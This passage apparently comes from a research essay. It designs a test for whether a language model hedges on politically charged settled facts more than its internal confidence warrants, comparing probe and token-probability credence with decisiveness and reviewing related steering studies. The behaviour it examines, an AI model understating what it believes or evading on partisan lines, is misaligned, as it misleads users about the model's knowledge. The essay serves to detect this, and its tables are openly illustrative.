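The judge might read the same hedge differently on a political topic. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a fixed mapping from hedges to ranges of probability, based on psycholinguistic research. Such a mapping would give "probably" the same range in all four groups, although the researcher would still have to decide which range fits "experts disagree".

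Suppose the averages came out like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Evidence | Topic | Credence | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Charged | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Strong | Neutral | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Weak | Charged | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Weak | Neutral | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The *excess gap* is the charged gap minus the neutral gap at the same strength of evidence:

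- strong evidence: 0.39 − 0.07 = 0.32
- weak evidence: 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04

The model is about equally confident in politically charged and neutral facts that are settled by evidence, but it states the charged ones much less firmly. Its general habit of hedging accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.39 gap. On open questions, it hedges about as much as its confidence warrants, whether or not the topic is political. This pattern would be good evidence that the model is evading settled political facts.

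Other results would point elsewhere:

| Excess gap, strong evidence | Excess gap, weak evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.04 | Evasion on settled charged facts |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | Internal confidence may be inflated on all political questions |
| 0.02 | 0.02, with all four gaps large | General caution, unrelated to politics |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Plain answers on settled facts, and suitable hedging on open ones despite a strong internal lean |
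| −0.15 | 0.00 | Firmer wording on charged facts than on neutral ones |

The weak-evidence questions mainly test the credence measure. If a reader takes "experts disagree" to mean 0.50, a model with a credence of 0.60 can't have a gap above 0.10 unless its wording favors the opposite answer. A model that hedges on every political question would still have a small gap on the weak-evidence ones. A large gap there requires high credence in an answer the evidence doesn't support, which suggests the internal signal is overconfident.

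If the model really doubted the charged facts, the values in the credence column would be lower. With credence at 0.65 and decisiveness at 0.60, for example, the gap would be only 0.05, and the model would be reporting its uncertainty faithfully. The model would still be wrong to doubt those facts, but the error would come from what it had learned.

The test needs a fair number of questions. If gaps within each group had a standard deviation of 0.25, then 50 questions per group would give each excess gap a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.10. The interval would be 0.22 to 0.42 for the strong-evidence group and −0.06 to 0.14 for the weak-evidence group. The difference of 0.28 between the groups would have a margin of about 0.14. Researchers should also finalize the list of questions before reading any replies. When Madras and colleagues had AI agents search for patterns in other models'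 behaviour without statistical safeguards, 40 to 95 percent of the reported patterns failed to replicate, depending on the method.

### Controls

As in the tests of truth probes, the settled charged facts should be split evenly between the two political sides and matched for familiarity. An average excess of 0.32 could come from 0.32 on both sides, which fits a policy of balance, or from 0.60 on one side and 0.04 on the other, which would be partisan evasion.

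In the running example, the warming claim has a token probability of 0.96, a probe score of 0.90 and a share of 0.80 among sampled answers that take a side. Subtracting the decisiveness of 0.50 leaves gaps of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.30. All three measures show a gap, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used, though a cautious researcher would report the smallest gap. If only the probe showed a gap, measurement error would be the more likely explanation. Instruction tuning could still inflate more than one measure at once, so the researcher should also check each measure's calibration on charged questions with known answers.

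If a researcher could remove a model's hedging without changing its internal confidence or anything else, a plain and correct answer would be strong evidence that the model already had that answer available. Ji and colleagues found a candidate for this intervention, a direction for expressed uncertainty, by comparing a model's activations on questions it answered firmly with those on questions it hedged heavily. Adding the direction made three small models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction from one trivia set also worked on two others.

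Steering with this direction may also change the model's credence. Models hedge most on questions they can't answer, so the direction may partly represent ignorance. When Ji and colleagues used it to match Llama's wording to its semantic entropy, correct answers fell only from 48.5 to 46.4 percent, while refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 percent. The model kept most of its knowledge, but these figures don't measure its credence before and after.

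Mazzaccara and colleagues changed a model's hedging by adjusting only 20 internal features. Suppressing them cut the rate of correct hedging in the box stories from 99 percent to zero. Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but brought only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings below 5. The model already put 95 percent of its probability on a rating of 5, which made the ratings hard to shift, so this difference may not show that amplification changed the wording and left confidence intact.

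The box stories also show that removing a hedge can create a false assertion. The researcher should therefore test the intervention on open questions too, and sample many replies. Suppose that without the hedge, a model names human activity as the cause of warming in 19 of 20 replies but splits 11 to 9 on the minimum wage. The model probably had the warming answer all along. If its minimum wage replies were just as one-sided, the intervention may simply have made it more assertive.

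### The closest published studies

No published study appears to have run this test, but several contain parts of it.

| Study | Charged facts | Hedging in free text | Internal confidence in the fact | Matched neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qi and Lerman | Some | No | Partly | No |
| Madras and colleagues | Some disputed questions | Yes | No | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly requests for arguments | Yes, through the helpfulness score | No | No |

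Cheon's study comes closest on subject matter and also used probes, but they detected whether the *user* sounded sceptical. The probes separated neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72 percent of the time in Mistral. Mistral's answers also changed least under pressure in single replies, perhaps because the model barely represented the scepticism internally. Applying truth probes to the climate facts in the same prompts, and adding matched questions on an uncontroversial topic such as tides, would supply much of the missing evidence.

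Madras and colleagues counted hedge words in GPT-4o-mini's answers to disputed questions in areas such as nutrition, history and economics. A low count may indicate overconfidence, but without a measure of the model's internal confidence, it could also mean that this confidence was high.
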